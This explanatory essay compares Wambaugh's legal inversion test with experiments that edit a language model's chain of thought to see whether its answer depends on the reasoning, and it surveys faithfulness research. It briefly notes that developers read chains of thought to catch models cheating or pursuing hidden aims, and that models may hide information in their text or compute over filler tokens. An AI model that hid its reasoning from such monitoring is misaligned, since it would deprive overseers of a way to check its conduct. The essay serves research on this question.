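# Wambaugh's inversion test applied to a language model's stated reasoning

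## The legal test and a model's written reasoning

Lawyers use Wambaugh's inversion test to work out which statements in a court's judgment the decision depended on. The reader replaces a statement with its opposite and asks whether the court could still have reached the same decision. If it could, the decision did not depend on the statement. Eugene Wambaugh, an American legal scholar who taught at Harvard, published the test in an 1892 textbook on reading cases.

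Many language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write out a passage of reasoning before they give an answer. Researchers investigate whether the answer depended on that reasoning by altering a sentence of it, running the model again and checking whether the answer changes. This method resembles Wambaugh's test, although the researchers do not appear to have taken the idea from him, and lawyers ran into several of the same difficulties first.

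### Precedent, ratio and dictum

In common-law countries such as England, the United States and India, courts must follow many earlier decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* distinguishes this duty from giving weight to an earlier decision because the judges probably got the law right. A precedent partly makes the law, so a later court that lacks the power to overrule it must follow it or point to a relevant difference between the two cases, even if the earlier judges were mistaken. Most cases create no precedent, because the parties disagree only about what happened.

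It therefore matters exactly what a court decided, but judgments do not make this easy to see. In a typical judgment, the judge recites the facts, identifies the disputed question of law, reasons about it, rules on it and declares who wins. The judge may also comment on matters that do not affect the result. Lawyers call the proposition of law on which the decision rests the *ratio decidendi*, and it binds later courts. A statement that the decision did not need is an *obiter dictum*, which Mahoney, in *Ratio Decidendi*, translates as "said by the way". Later courts may find a dictum persuasive, but they need not follow it. Judges rarely mark which sentence is the ratio, and when they do try to formulate it, their wording is not binding, so later readers have to construct the ratio from the judgment as a whole.

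*Judging Under the Constitution* (Leval, 2006), written by a US federal appeals judge, gives two reasons for distinguishing holdings from dicta, one about authority and one about quality. American courts have the power to decide cases, and they make law only as a by-product of deciding them consistently. Dicta are also less well tested. The parties have little reason to argue a point that cannot affect the result, so the judge may hear no opposing case, and there may be no concrete facts against which to try the rule out. Nobody can appeal against a dictum, and colleagues who review a draft opinion mostly check the outcome and the reasoning that leads to it. Leval adds that judges take less care over a rule in a dictum because they do not have to accept its consequences in the case before them.

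In one of Leval's examples, a dictum had no bearing on the result. An Irishman named Quinn was resisting extradition, and would have succeeded if his crime had been "incidental" to an uprising. The judges found that there had been no uprising, so Quinn lost. They also discussed at length what "incidental" meant and took a view that favoured Quinn, but he would have lost under the opposite view too. Yet the same appeals court later rebuked a lower-court judge for declining to follow that discussion, and declared it binding whether or not it had been necessary to the earlier result.

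*Much Ado About Dictum* (Blackman, 2013) relays an empirical study which found that US federal courts of appeals meaningfully invoke the distinction between ratio and dictum in about one case in 4,000. So the distinction seems firmer in theory than in daily practice, at least in the United States.

### Wambaugh's procedure

In *The study of cases*, Wambaugh set out the test as a sequence of instructions, which Subramanian (2017) quotes in full in *Eugene Wambaugh's Inversion Test And Its Applicability To The 'Right To Privacy'*. The reader must "first frame carefully the supposed proposition of law" and then insert "a word reversing its meaning". Finally, the reader asks whether "the decision could have been the same" if the judges had accepted the reversed proposition and had it in mind when they ruled.

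If the answer is yes, the case is not a precedent for the original proposition, "however excellent" that proposition may be. If the answer is no, the case is a precedent for it, "and possibly for other propositions also". A decision may need several propositions at once, so finding one does not rule out the rest. Neither answer shows whether the proposition is correct, since an accurate statement of the law can still be a dictum.

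In an invented case, a customer falls in a shop and sues the owner. The law allows two years to bring such a claim, and the customer files two years and five months after the fall. The judge dismisses the claim, writing that a claim filed after two years cannot proceed. The judge also writes that the customer was rude to the shop's staff.

The supposed proposition is "a claim filed more than two years after the injury cannot proceed". Reversed, it becomes "a claim filed more than two years after the injury can proceed". Lateness was the only ground for dismissing the claim, so a judge who believed the reversed proposition could not have reached the same decision. The case is therefore a precedent for the time limit.

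Wambaugh's test applies to propositions of law, and the remark about rudeness is a comment on someone's behaviour, so the reader first has to work out what legal proposition it might stand for. Perhaps it is "a claimant's rudeness counts against the claim". The reversed proposition is that rudeness does not count against the claim. The judge could still have dismissed the claim for being five months late, so the remark is a dictum.

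The dismissal depended on the date of filing as much as on the rule, since it would have had no basis if the customer had filed within two years. Lawyers still do not call the date the ratio. In *Career Institute Educational Society versus Om Shree Thakurji Educational Society* (2023), the Supreme Court of India stressed that only the principle of law operates as precedent, not findings of fact. The ratio is thus narrower than "whatever the decision needed". That restriction serves the purposes of precedent, and there is no reason to carry it over to a language model, whose answer may depend on a date, a sum or a rule.

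Leval offers a variant of the test and illustrates it with a card game whose rules are still unsettled. One player holds three Jacks and the other a pair of Queens. The court awards the game to the player with three Jacks and explains that Queens beat Jacks when held in equal numbers, but that three of a kind always beats a pair. If the first statement were reversed, so that Jacks beat Queens, the three Jacks would still win for the same reason, so the statement about Queens is a dictum.

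Leval's version differs from Wambaugh's in two ways. The reader may replace the proposition with whatever alternative the court rejected, instead of simply negating it. And a proposition counts as dictum only if neither the judgment *nor the reasoning that supports it* would have to change. The choice of alternative can change the result. In the shop case, replacing the two-year limit with a six-year limit saves the claim, but with a one-year limit the claim still fails. Anyone who tried only the one-year limit would wrongly conclude that the rule about time made no difference to the outcome.

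Even when applied carefully, the test does not classify every sentence. According to Leval, some propositions support the result only remotely and cannot be confidently classified as holding or dictum. The test also works poorly when a court gives two grounds that would each have been enough, though Pratap (2022), in *Law of Precedent and Applicability of Inversion Test*, cites several courts that treat both grounds as binding. Nor can the test reveal a motive that the judge never wrote down.

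### From reversing to removing

Wambaugh told the reader to reverse the proposition, but many later accounts have the reader remove it, often without any sign that the writer noticed the difference. Subramanian quotes the original wording, then explains a few lines later that one applies the test by simply taking the proposition out of the judgment, as if it were non-existent. Six months after that article, the Supreme Court of India used very similar language in *State of Gujarat v. Utility Users' Welfare Association*, a dispute over who may chair an electricity commission. Law Web's *What is inversion test for determining ratio decidendi?* (2018) reproduces the passage, in which to invert a proposition is "to remove from the text of the judgment as if it did not exist". At the time of the article, Subramanian was a clerk to Justice Sanjay Kishan Kaul, who wrote the 2018 judgment.

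When the judges applied the test, however, they went back to reversing the proposition rather than removing it. An earlier bench had accepted that a judge should chair such a commission. Bar and Bench's *The creeping presence of the Inversion Test* recounts that the Court supposed instead that "the Chairman need not be a judicial member", and found that the earlier decision, which concerned the interpretation of a different provision, would have stood. The view about the chairman was therefore a dictum. Five years later, in *Career Institute*, the Supreme Court of India repeated the removal wording and credited it to the 2018 case.

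The Supreme Court of India described two versions of the test in *Property Owners Association & Ors. v. State of Maharashtra & Ors* (2024). The reader may hypothetically remove the proposition or assume that the court decided it the opposite way. The dispute was over a single sentence in an older tax case, *Mafatlal*, saying that the "material resources of the community" include privately owned ones. *Mafatlal* was about whether manufacturers could reclaim unlawfully collected taxes after passing the cost on to their customers. The judges in 2024 supposed that the older court had written the opposite about private resources, concluded that its answer on refunds would have been the same, and classed the sentence as obiter.

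Removing a sentence and reversing it can give different results, as the shop case shows. If we delete only the sentence about the two-year limit, a judge who knows the law can still dismiss the claim without stating the limit. Read literally, the test then makes the limit a dictum, which is absurd. If we instead replace the sentence with one saying that late claims can proceed, the dismissal has no legal basis. Lawyers avoid the absurd result because they imagine the court deciding without the rule, rather than just deleting the sentence from the opinion. With a language model, we edit the written text, so the difference between removal and reversal matters much more.

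The wording also changed in a smaller way. Wambaugh asked whether the decision *could* have been the same, so one lawful route to the old result is enough for a yes. The Indian judges ask whether it *would* have been the same, which requires a view about what the court would actually have done.

### What a language model writes before it answers

A language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. Given the text so far, it calculates a probability for every token that might come next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats the process with the longer text.

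The *chain of thought* is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. A *step* is one unit of it, usually a sentence. Suppose someone gives a model the facts of the shop case and asks whether the claim can proceed. The model might write four steps before answering "No": the fall happened on 3 March 2021; the customer filed on 10 August 2023; the limit is two years; and more than two years had passed.

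The model produces that answer from the question and the chain of thought together. Let *q* be the question, *r* the written reasoning and *a* the answer. The model first produces *r* with probability P(*r* | *q*), and then produces *a* with probability P(*a* | *q*, *r*). Because *q* appears in the second expression as well as the first, the model can still use the dates in the question when it reaches the answer.

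The model could therefore have arrived at "No" in more than one way. It may have relied on the written steps, as a person doing long division relies on the figures already on the paper. Or it may have needed only the question, in which case the steps were accurate but did not affect the answer. It might also have needed the step that states the limit and ignored the one that compares the dates. Reading the four steps will not settle which of these happened, because they make a sound argument for "No" in every case.

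Whether a model's answer depended on its stated reasoning matters in practice. A user who checks the reasoning for mistakes and is reassured to find none is assuming that a mistake there would have affected the answer. Developers and safety researchers read chains of thought to see whether a model is cheating at a task or pursuing something it should not. If the answer did not depend on the text, an innocent-looking chain of thought is much weaker evidence that the model is doing neither. The question also matters for predicting the next case, which is what lawyers care about most. If the two-year limit produced "No", a claim filed after 23 months should produce "Yes". If some other feature of the question produced "No", that prediction may fail.

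### Imagining a decision and running it again

A lawyer who applies Wambaugh's test can only imagine the court deciding again. In the dispute over *Mafatlal*, counsel for one side argued that the sentence about private property was obiter. Counsel for the other argued that the issue had arisen directly and the sentence was binding, and the Solicitor General added that two further opinions in the case had also discussed the constitutional article in question. The Supreme Court of India could not have the *Mafatlal* bench rule again with the sentence reversed, so it had to reason about what the bench would have decided. It said that the broader constitutional values of economic justice would have remained in place, and that the tax was already in the government's hands, so no question of distributing private property arose. This argument is persuasive, but it is still one court's opinion about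 what another court would have done.

An experimenter can rerun a model on the same question after editing its chain of thought, for example by replacing "the limit is two years" with "there is no time limit", and have it answer from the altered text. This compares P(*a* | *q*, *r*) with P(*a* | *q*, *r′*), where *r′* is the edited reasoning. In the usual kind of experiment, the model starts each run from exactly the text it receives, with no memory of earlier runs, whereas a judge asked to reconsider would remember the first decision and might well defend it. The experimenter can also repeat the run a hundred times, or restore the original sentence and edit a different one.

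Rerunning the model introduces chance, a difficulty the lawyer does not face in this form. Because the software draws tokens at random, the same text can lead to "No" on one run and "Yes" on another, so a single changed answer after an edit may be luck. The obvious remedy is to run both versions many times and compare how often each answer comes up. These counts also measure the difference between *could* and *would*. If the model still answers "No" in two runs out of ten after the edit, the decision could have been the same, but usually would not have been.

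Another approach is to hold the randomness fixed. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) treats sampling as adding a random number to the model's score for each candidate token and choosing the token with the highest total. If the random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, each token is chosen with exactly the probability the model assigns it. An experimenter who intervenes but keeps the random numbers from the original run gets the one text that would have followed on that occasion. This is closer to Wambaugh's question than a comparison of averages, because Wambaugh was asking about one decision by one court. The method assumes a particular way that chance enters the process. The paper justifies this assumption on the grounds that this way of modelling choices is simple and has a long record in research on decision-making, and it leaves room for other kinds of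 noise.

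## Stating the claim to be tested

"The answer depended on this step" can mean several things, and an edit that establishes one of them may not establish the others. An experimenter therefore has to decide which meaning to test before editing the text.

### From a legal question to a causal one

No published work appears to apply Wambaugh's test to language models under his name. The closest match is *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, which argues that the reasons given for a conclusion must be causally relevant to it. If replacing an assertion in the reasoning with its logical negation leaves the answer unchanged, the assertion is "irrelevant and should not be used". This is nearly Wambaugh's instruction, but Barez and colleagues draw a harsher conclusion from it. They treat a step that doesn't affect the answer as a bad justification, whereas Wambaugh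 allowed that a dictum could be an excellent statement of the law.

The analogy holds for the core of the procedure. The lawyer and the experimenter both reverse one statement, leave the rest of the situation unchanged and look at the result. In both cases, the result does not show whether the statement is true or whether other statements also mattered.

The analogy is limited because the lawyer asks whether the decision could legally stand without the proposition, while the experimenter asks a causal question, whether the model would still give the same answer without it. *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* argues that the law is concerned with an institution's justifying reasons, not with what motivated the people who act for it. If the judge in the shop case dismissed the claim because he disliked the customer, but wrote an opinion about the two-year limit,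 the limit would still be the ratio. An investigator studying a model would want to find the equivalent of that unwritten dislike.

The two tests also apply to different objects. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) points out that the ratio is an abstract legal concept. A lawyer can therefore reverse a proposition that the judge never put into words, but an experimenter can edit only the sentences the model wrote. If a model relies on the two-year limit without writing it down, the experimenter has no step to reverse. Lawyers also disagree about where in a judgment the ratio lies. *What About the Precedent* (2021) contrasts Lord Halsbury, who found it in the judge's arguments, with Arthur Goodhart, a legal scholar who tied it to the facts that the judge treated as material. An experimenter can test both facts and arguments, and so does not have to choose between these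 views.

### The effect of a step

Let the chain of thought consist of *n* steps, *s*₁ to *s*ₙ. Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, sets out a notation for how a model gets from the question *q* to the answer *a*. Each step depends on the question and on the steps before it:

*s*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ(*q*, *s*₁, …, *s*ᵢ₋₁; *θ*) + *ε*ᵢ

The answer depends on the question and on all the steps:

*a* = *f*ₐ(*q*, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ; *θ*)

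Here *f*ᵢ and *f*ₐ are the functions the model computes, *θ* stands for its parameters (the numbers fixed by training), and *ε*ᵢ stands for the chance involved in drawing tokens. The plus sign means only that chance plays a part, since a random number can't literally be added to text. Drawing the answer's tokens also involves chance, so it is safer to define an effect in terms of probabilities.

Intervening on step *k* means setting its text by hand. The notation do(*s*ₖ = *s′*ₖ), from Judea Pearl's work on causation, means that the experimenter replaces whatever the model wrote with the new text *s′*ₖ. This differs from collecting runs in which the model happened to write *s′*ₖ. In those runs, whatever led the model to write "there is no time limit" might also have led it to an unusual answer, even if the sentence had no influence on the answer. Setting the text by hand rules out that explanation.

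Let *a*₀ be the answer in the original run. The effect of step *k* is then the fall in the probability of that answer:

*E*ₖ = P(*a*₀ | *q*, step *k* as written) − P(*a*₀ | *q*, do(*s*ₖ = *s′*ₖ))

The steps before *k* are identical in both terms. The experimenter must at least treat the steps after *k* the same way in both, either by keeping them or by having the model rewrite them.

In the shop case, suppose the model answers "No" in 19 runs out of 20 from the original text. After the experimenter replaces "the limit is two years" with "there is no time limit", it answers "No" in 4 runs out of 20. The effect is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. An effect of zero means the edit made no difference. A negative effect means the edit made the original answer more likely, which could happen if the original step had raised a doubt about that answer. The result applies only to this question, chain of thought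 and replacement. If the replacement had been the one-year limit, the effect might have been close to zero.

Khanzadeh uses a different measure, *φ* = 1 − *S*(*a*, *a*\*), where *a*\* is the answer after the edit and *S* is a score between 0 and 1 for how similar the two answers are in meaning. A second language model supplies the score. The measure suits paragraph-length answers, which rarely match word for word, but it makes the result depend on another model's judgement.

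### Sensitive, load-bearing, faithful

The weakest claim is that the answer is *sensitive* to the text of the step, meaning that changing the text changes the probability of the answer. *E*ₖ measures this sensitivity, and editing the step and doing enough runs can establish the claim.

A stronger claim is that the step was *load-bearing*, meaning that its content made a causal difference to the answer in the original run. Suppose the model had learned the two-year limit in training and would have answered "No" from the dates in the question even without the step that states the limit. When the experimenter inserts "there is no time limit", the model follows that sentence and answers "Yes". The inserted sentence produced this large effect, and the original step may have contributed nothing to the original answer.

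An answer can also depend on something about a step other than its content. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses paraphrase to look for encoded reasoning. If rewording the text without changing its meaning breaks the reasoning, the model was relying on something besides the meaning that a reader sees. Barez and colleagues also cite experiments in which meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, helped models solve problems they had previously failed. A step may therefore help merely by giving the model more tokens over which to compute. Calling a step load-bearing requires comparison edits, such as a paraphrase that should not change the answer.

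A small effect can also mislead. In one of Khanzadeh's cases, the experiment forced an AI system to begin from a premise denying that humans cause global warming. The system wrote the remaining steps itself and reached almost the same answer as before, with a similarity of 0.97. Khanzadeh takes this to confirm that the reasoning was a justification added after the fact. But Khanzadeh also reports that the systems often corrected the premise in a later step and returned to their usual position. If that happened here, the corrected steps may have produced the answer, so the result does not show that the written reasoning had no effect on it.

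The strongest claim is that the stated reasoning is *faithful*, meaning that it matches the process that produced the answer. Barez and colleagues require faithful reasoning to be sound, causally relevant and complete, where complete means that it discloses all the relevant causes. They give the example of a model finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. It works out that the third side is 13 cm and adds the sides to get 30 cm. If the prompt includes a false hint that the sides add up to 32 cm, the model may copy 32 into its last step without mentioning the hint. That step could be load-bearing, since editing it might well change the answer, but the reasoning would still be incomplete. Editing the written steps cannot expose the hint, because none of them mentions it.

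A text edit directly supports the claim that the model's answer is sensitive to its stated reasoning. With suitable comparisons, it can also support the claim that the model relied on a particular step to reach that answer. It cannot establish that the reasoning as a whole is faithful, although it can provide evidence that the reasoning is unfaithful.

### The self-consistency objection

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that tests of this kind measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not whether its explanations are faithful. A faithful explanation has to reflect the process that produced the answer, and the existing tests change the model's input and compare its outputs without examining what happens in between. A faithful model would have to pass, but so could a model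 that produces its answers by one internal process and its explanations by another. A pass is also provisional, because the experimenter may not yet have found the edit that exposes an inconsistency. Parcalabescu and Frank compare this to a police officer who has to question a suspect for hours before finding an inconsistency in the suspect's story.

They also ran eight tests on eleven models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the share of examples that passed as faithful for one small Llama 2 model ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, barely responded to the edits. It therefore scored 0% on a test that cuts the reasoning short, where a changed answer counts as faithful, and 100% on a test that paraphrases the reasoning, where an unchanged answer does. The disagreement between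 tests does not prove that they all fail, because they measure different properties and could disagree even if each were accurate. But GPT-2's scores are a good reason to report how the edits affect the answer instead of a pass mark labelled "faithfulness".

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, reply that such tests do reveal something about the reasoning process. If changing an input shifts the model's output probabilities, the process depends on that input in that context. They add that looking inside the model can also mislead. One method, which searched internal activity for signs that the model "knows" a statement to be untrue, often found features unrelated to knowledge.

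Both positions are reasonable, but they bear on different claims. The objection does not undermine the claim that the answer is sensitive to the chain of thought, because sensitivity concerns how outputs respond to inputs, and the chain of thought is an input to the answer. It partly weakens the claim that a step is load-bearing, because different internal processes can produce the same outputs, and internal tests can help tell them apart. It succeeds against the claim that the reasoning describes the whole process, because text edits alone cannot show this.

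Siegel and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has *explanatory* faithfulness if it reflects how the model made its decision. *Causal* faithfulness also requires that the answer depend on the written reasoning. An explanation written after the answer cannot have caused it, but may still describe the decision accurately.

To measure explanatory faithfulness, researchers usually edit the question and check whether the explanation mentions what they changed. Siegel and colleagues gave a model the sentence "Three people are riding a carriage pulled by four horses" and asked whether it followed that the horses were scrawny. The model put 75% on "neutral", meaning that the sentence left the matter open. When they described the horses as "joyous", it put 94% on "contradiction", and its explanation mentioned the new word, saying that joyous horses are not scrawny.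 In another example, from *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025), a model was nearly certain that a text left open whether a man was outdoors. When the researchers inserted "greyish" before "building", the model became 94% confident that he was outdoors, but its explanation never mentioned the colour.

*Walk the Talk?* (2025) makes a similar comparison for whole concepts, between each concept's effect on the answer and the effect that the model's explanations imply. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) acknowledges the limits of this approach and describes observable influence as a proxy for internal computation.

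Editing a step of the chain of thought tests the causal side of the distinction. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) similarly treats such an edit as concerning how the model decides, given the text it has generated, and not how it explains an already fixed answer. Siegel and colleagues give two reasons for measuring causal dependence separately. A capable model may not need written reasoning for a given task, so an accurate chain of thought may have no effect on the answer. A model may also depend on its text while using words in ways a human reader would not, or even hiding information in them. A step with a small *E*ₖ may therefore still be accurate, and reasoning with a large *E*ₖ may still be uninformative to a reader.

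### Choices to make before the first edit

The experimenter first has to divide the text into steps. In the triangle example, the model writes that it knows two sides, 5 cm and 12 cm, and that it needs to find the third. Editing both statements together would not show which one mattered, but editing only the lengths may have little effect, because they also appear in the question and in later calculations. A sentence is a sensible default, since it usually makes one point and has a recognisable opposite, though a calculation spread over several lines may work better as a single step. It is best to set the boundaries before seeing any results, because the experimenter may otherwise be tempted to redraw them until some step shows an effect.

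Whether the later steps are kept or rewritten can reverse the result. Suppose the experimenter changes the third side of the triangle from 13 cm to 15 cm. If the next step still reads "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 30 cm", the model will probably answer 30, and the effect will be close to zero. If the model has to rewrite that step, it may well add 5, 12 and 15 and answer 32, and the effect will be close to one. Keeping the later steps isolates the edited step's direct influence on the answer. Rewriting them also includes the influence that passes through the later text. This matches Wambaugh's question more closely, because a judge who accepted the opposite proposition would have written a different opinion from that point on, but it also lets the model correct the edited step.

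The tester must also choose whether to count changed answers or measure shifts in probability. Siegel and colleagues object to counting because a rise in an answer's probability from 49% to 51% can change the model's preferred answer, while a rise from 1% to 49% may not, although the shift is 24 times as large. They measure the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability across all possible answers. With only two possible answers, this is 0.02 for the smaller shift and 0.48 for the larger. *E*ₖ tracks only the original answer's probability, so it shows the direction of the change but misses probability that moves between the other answers.

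In practice the choice often matters less than this example suggests. In a 2025 study of 75 models, Siegel and colleagues found that a faithfulness score based on changed answers accounted for 92% of the variation in a score based on probabilities. Changed answers are also easier to record, because companies do not always reveal their commercial models' token probabilities. But the scores in the study summarise many examples, few of which were borderline. An experimenter testing one step of one chain of thought may be looking at a borderline case, and should use probabilities or estimate them from repeated runs.

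It also matters whether the model can answer without any reasoning. Parcalabescu and Frank give the example of a model asked for the value of 3! (1 × 2 × 3). The experimenter corrupts the reasoning so that it gives the product as 8, and the model still answers 6. One common test counts this as unfaithful, on the assumption that the model needed the reasoning. But a model that can answer the question unaided may have followed the question instead of the corrupted text. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, which introduced the test, found that how much models use what they write varies greatly between tasks. Khanzadeh's results similarly differ by subject. Reversing the first step left the answer essentially unchanged for 96% of science questions but only 20% of mathematical ones. Those percentages deserve caution, because the paper describes its sample as 500 queries in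 one place and 30 reasoning traces in another.

A simple precaution is to ask the question with no chain of thought and record how often *a*₀ comes up. If the model nearly always gives that answer anyway, we should expect individual steps to have small effects. Those small effects do not show that the model ignored its reasoning in the original run, only that it could have reached the same answer without it. If the answer is rare without reasoning and common with it, the reasoning as a whole affects the answer, and it makes sense to look for the steps responsible.

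Finally, some steps state the answer. If the experimenter changes "the perimeter is 30 cm" to "the perimeter is 32 cm" just before the model replies, the model may copy the new figure. The effect would be large, but it would show little more than that the model can read its own conclusion. Similarly, reversing the sentence "the claim is dismissed" changes the outcome of a case, but lawyers don't call that sentence the ratio. It is best to leave such steps out of the count. If the later steps stay in place, the experimenter should also remove any statement of the answer from them, because it can hide the effect of everything before it, as the 30 did when the third side changed to 15. A model may state its answer early and then check it, so the search has to cover the whole chain of thought. If a sentence contains both reasoning and the answer, the experimenter can divide it, keeping "5 cm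 + 12 cm + 13 cm" and deleting "= 30 cm".

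## Choosing how to alter a step

An experimenter can alter a step in four main ways. *Deletion* removes the step. *Reversal* replaces it with its opposite. *Error insertion* introduces a specific mistake, such as a wrong date. *Resampling* discards the step and everything after it, then has the model continue from that point many times. Each edit produces a different alternative to compare with the original run, so the same step can appear essential under one edit and irrelevant under another.

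### Deletion and reversal in the shop case

If the experimenter deletes the step that gives the filing date, the model will very probably still answer "No", because the date is also in the question. Deleting the last step, which says that more than two years had passed, is also unlikely to change the answer, since the model can compare the dates again. Deletion shows whether the model can reach the answer without the sentence, but not whether it used the sentence in the original run.

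Suppose the experimenter replaces the last step with "the claim was filed in time". The dates still imply "No", but the new step implies "Yes". If the model answers "Yes", it is using the written conclusion about lateness instead of working it out again. If it answers "No", it may have ignored the new step or corrected it. The new step is only one inference away from the answer, which makes a large effect easier to get.

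It is worth trying both edits, because deleting a step can understate its role if the model recovers the missing information, while reversing it can overstate its role by adding information that the original run never contained. If deletion changes nothing and reversal changes the answer, the model responds to statements about lateness but could do without this one. If both change the answer, the step probably supplied information that the model could not easily recover.

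Deleting a step can also make later steps unclear. A later step may refer to "this period" when the step that introduced the period is gone. If the answer then changes, the cause may be the broken reference rather than the missing content. One remedy is to replace the deleted step with a harmless sentence.

Another variant hides the question, as in one version of the experiment in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), where the model answers from the corrupted reasoning alone. In the shop case, deleting the filing date would then leave the model with no other source for it. But this measures what the model can answer from the remaining text alone, and in the original run it also had the question.

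### The tests of 2023

Much of the later work builds on four tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, which Lanham, Chen and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, published in 2023. They used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and collected 100 chains of thought per question. The chains averaged four sentences, which is short by today's standards. Each test was meant to rule out one way that stated reasoning could be unfaithful.

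Two of the tests addressed *post-hoc* reasoning, which a model writes when its answer is already settled. In the truncation test, the researchers cut the chain of thought after each sentence and asked the model to answer immediately. If the answer was fixed after the first sentence, the remaining sentences did not affect it. In the added-mistakes test, a second model wrote a faulty version of one sentence and the original model continued from there. One question was to find what share of a population owned at least four televisions, given that 30% owned one and 24% of those owned four. The second model changed 24% to 20%. The original model then calculated 6%, found no such option and picked 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%.

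The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on school science questions. The two tests ranked the eight subjects in almost the same order. The ranking had little to do with how much the reasoning improved accuracy. On a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the answers depended on it more than in any other subject except algebra.

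The third test replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, to check whether the model benefited only from having more tokens to compute over. The dots did not improve accuracy. In the fourth test, another model paraphrased the reasoning without seeing the question, to check whether the original wording carried hidden information. Accuracy barely changed. Lanham and colleagues did not treat any of the tests as conclusive, and acknowledged that they had no independent view of the model's internal reasoning to check them against.

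The result about dots does not hold for newer models. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) had warned against extrapolating it to larger models. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* then found that filler text, such as a string of numbers, raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on competition mathematics from 45% to 51% without any written reasoning. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) traced such computation inside DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Moving the internal state stored at the filler positions from one example to another swapped the answers. An experimenter can therefore no longer assume that a model does no useful computation over a row of dots. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the entire chain of thought with a single "..." because earlier work had found repeated filler less reliable. A single ellipsis also leaves the model much less room to compute.

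The paraphrase result has not held up well either. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tested nine models trained to reason at length. Another model reworded the reasoning up to a chosen point, and the original model continued from there. Accuracy fell. The paraphrases had removed expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "let me check", which help these models catch their mistakes. So a paraphrase can change the answer even if the original contained no hidden code, and an experimenter who uses one as a control should keep the expressions of doubt.

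The four tests remain in use, but they often disagree. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) used them to examine whether models depend more on their reasoning in languages with less training text. On knowledge questions, added mistakes and paraphrase both pointed to greater dependence in those languages, whichever score the researchers used. With truncation, the direction of the trend depended on the score. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) compared such tests with labelled examples of faithful and unfaithful reasoning. On logic questions, agreement between the added-mistakes test and the labels ranged from 6 to 30 across four models, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. For truncation it ranged from −15 to 13. These results give little support for using either test to detect unfaithful reasoning, though a test that detects it poorly can still correctly measure whether the answer depends on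 a step.

In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026), fine-tuning models to do better on the added-mistakes test raised their score on it by 0.088 but lowered their paraphrase score by 0.058. Both changes make sense if the training made the models more sensitive to their text in general, because a model scores well on the added-mistakes test by changing its answer and on the paraphrase test by keeping it.

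### Inserting an error

An inserted error need not be the opposite of the original step. In the shop case, the experimenter could change the filing date from 10 August 2023 to 10 August 2022. A model that relies on the written date should then answer "Yes", because only 17 months would have passed. Changing the year to 2024 would be useless, since the claim would still be late and the expected answer would stay the same.

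Inserting an error is most informative in a calculation, because the wrong answer that should follow can be worked out in advance. After the triangle's third side changes from 13 cm to 15 cm, an answer of 32 is good evidence that the model used the written value, while 41 would show only that the edit had disrupted the calculation. Counting every change from a correct to an incorrect answer as the same kind of effect hides this difference.

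Error insertion can mislead when the text also states the answer. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) took worked solutions from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and corrupted the final third of each by swapping operations and raising numbers by one. A model with three billion parameters lost 76 percentage points of accuracy. When Garcia removed the closing line that stated the answer and repeated the experiment, the model lost only 4. It had mostly been copying the corrupted answer, so the first result did not show that the last steps of the calculation were crucial.

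Garcia also left the reasoning correct and changed only the stated answer. Several models with about seven billion parameters then got almost every problem wrong, while one with 32 billion followed the false answer only about 1% of the time. The effect therefore seems to be strongest in the small models that many of these experiments use. The solutions came with the problem set, so the experiment shows how models use supplied reasoning, which may differ from how they use their own.

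A model may keep its original answer despite an error in its reasoning because it never needed that reasoning, which is why Garcia also requires a question-only baseline. Or it may have read the edited step closely and caught the error. In experiments by von Recum and colleagues, models nearly always recovered from false facts and faulty steps, at least on problems that every model in the study had already solved.

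### Contradictory and irrelevant replacements

Writing edits by hand is slow, and the writer may unconsciously choose those that work. Khanzadeh automates reversal by having a second language model contradict a step in one of four ways: flipping the logic, reversing a fact, negating a premise, or exchanging cause and effect. The original model then rewrites all the later steps.

The experiments used only the first kind of contradiction, and only in the first step. On Khanzadeh's 0-to-1 measure of how far the answer's meaning changed, the average was 0.030 for science questions, 0.062 for general knowledge and 0.329 for mathematics. Khanzadeh concludes that the intermediate reasoning is not essential to the answer for factual questions. The experiments don't support a conclusion that broad, because first steps often just restate part of the question, as the date of the fall does in the shop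 case, and a model that can look back at the question can easily recover from a contradiction there. Testing the later steps would require editing them too.

In *LIFT*, Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) instead replace a step with an irrelevant fact. This is closer to deletion, but a sentence of a similar kind fills the gap. They built a collection of about 350,000 facts and sums, grouped by subject. For each step, their program finds the closest group, picks the fact from that group that least resembles the step, and has the model rewrite it in the style of the original. In the shop case, the program might replace the two-year limit with a fact about some unrelated law.

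The model then continues from the altered step, and the score for step *i* is the drop in the log-probability of the original answer:

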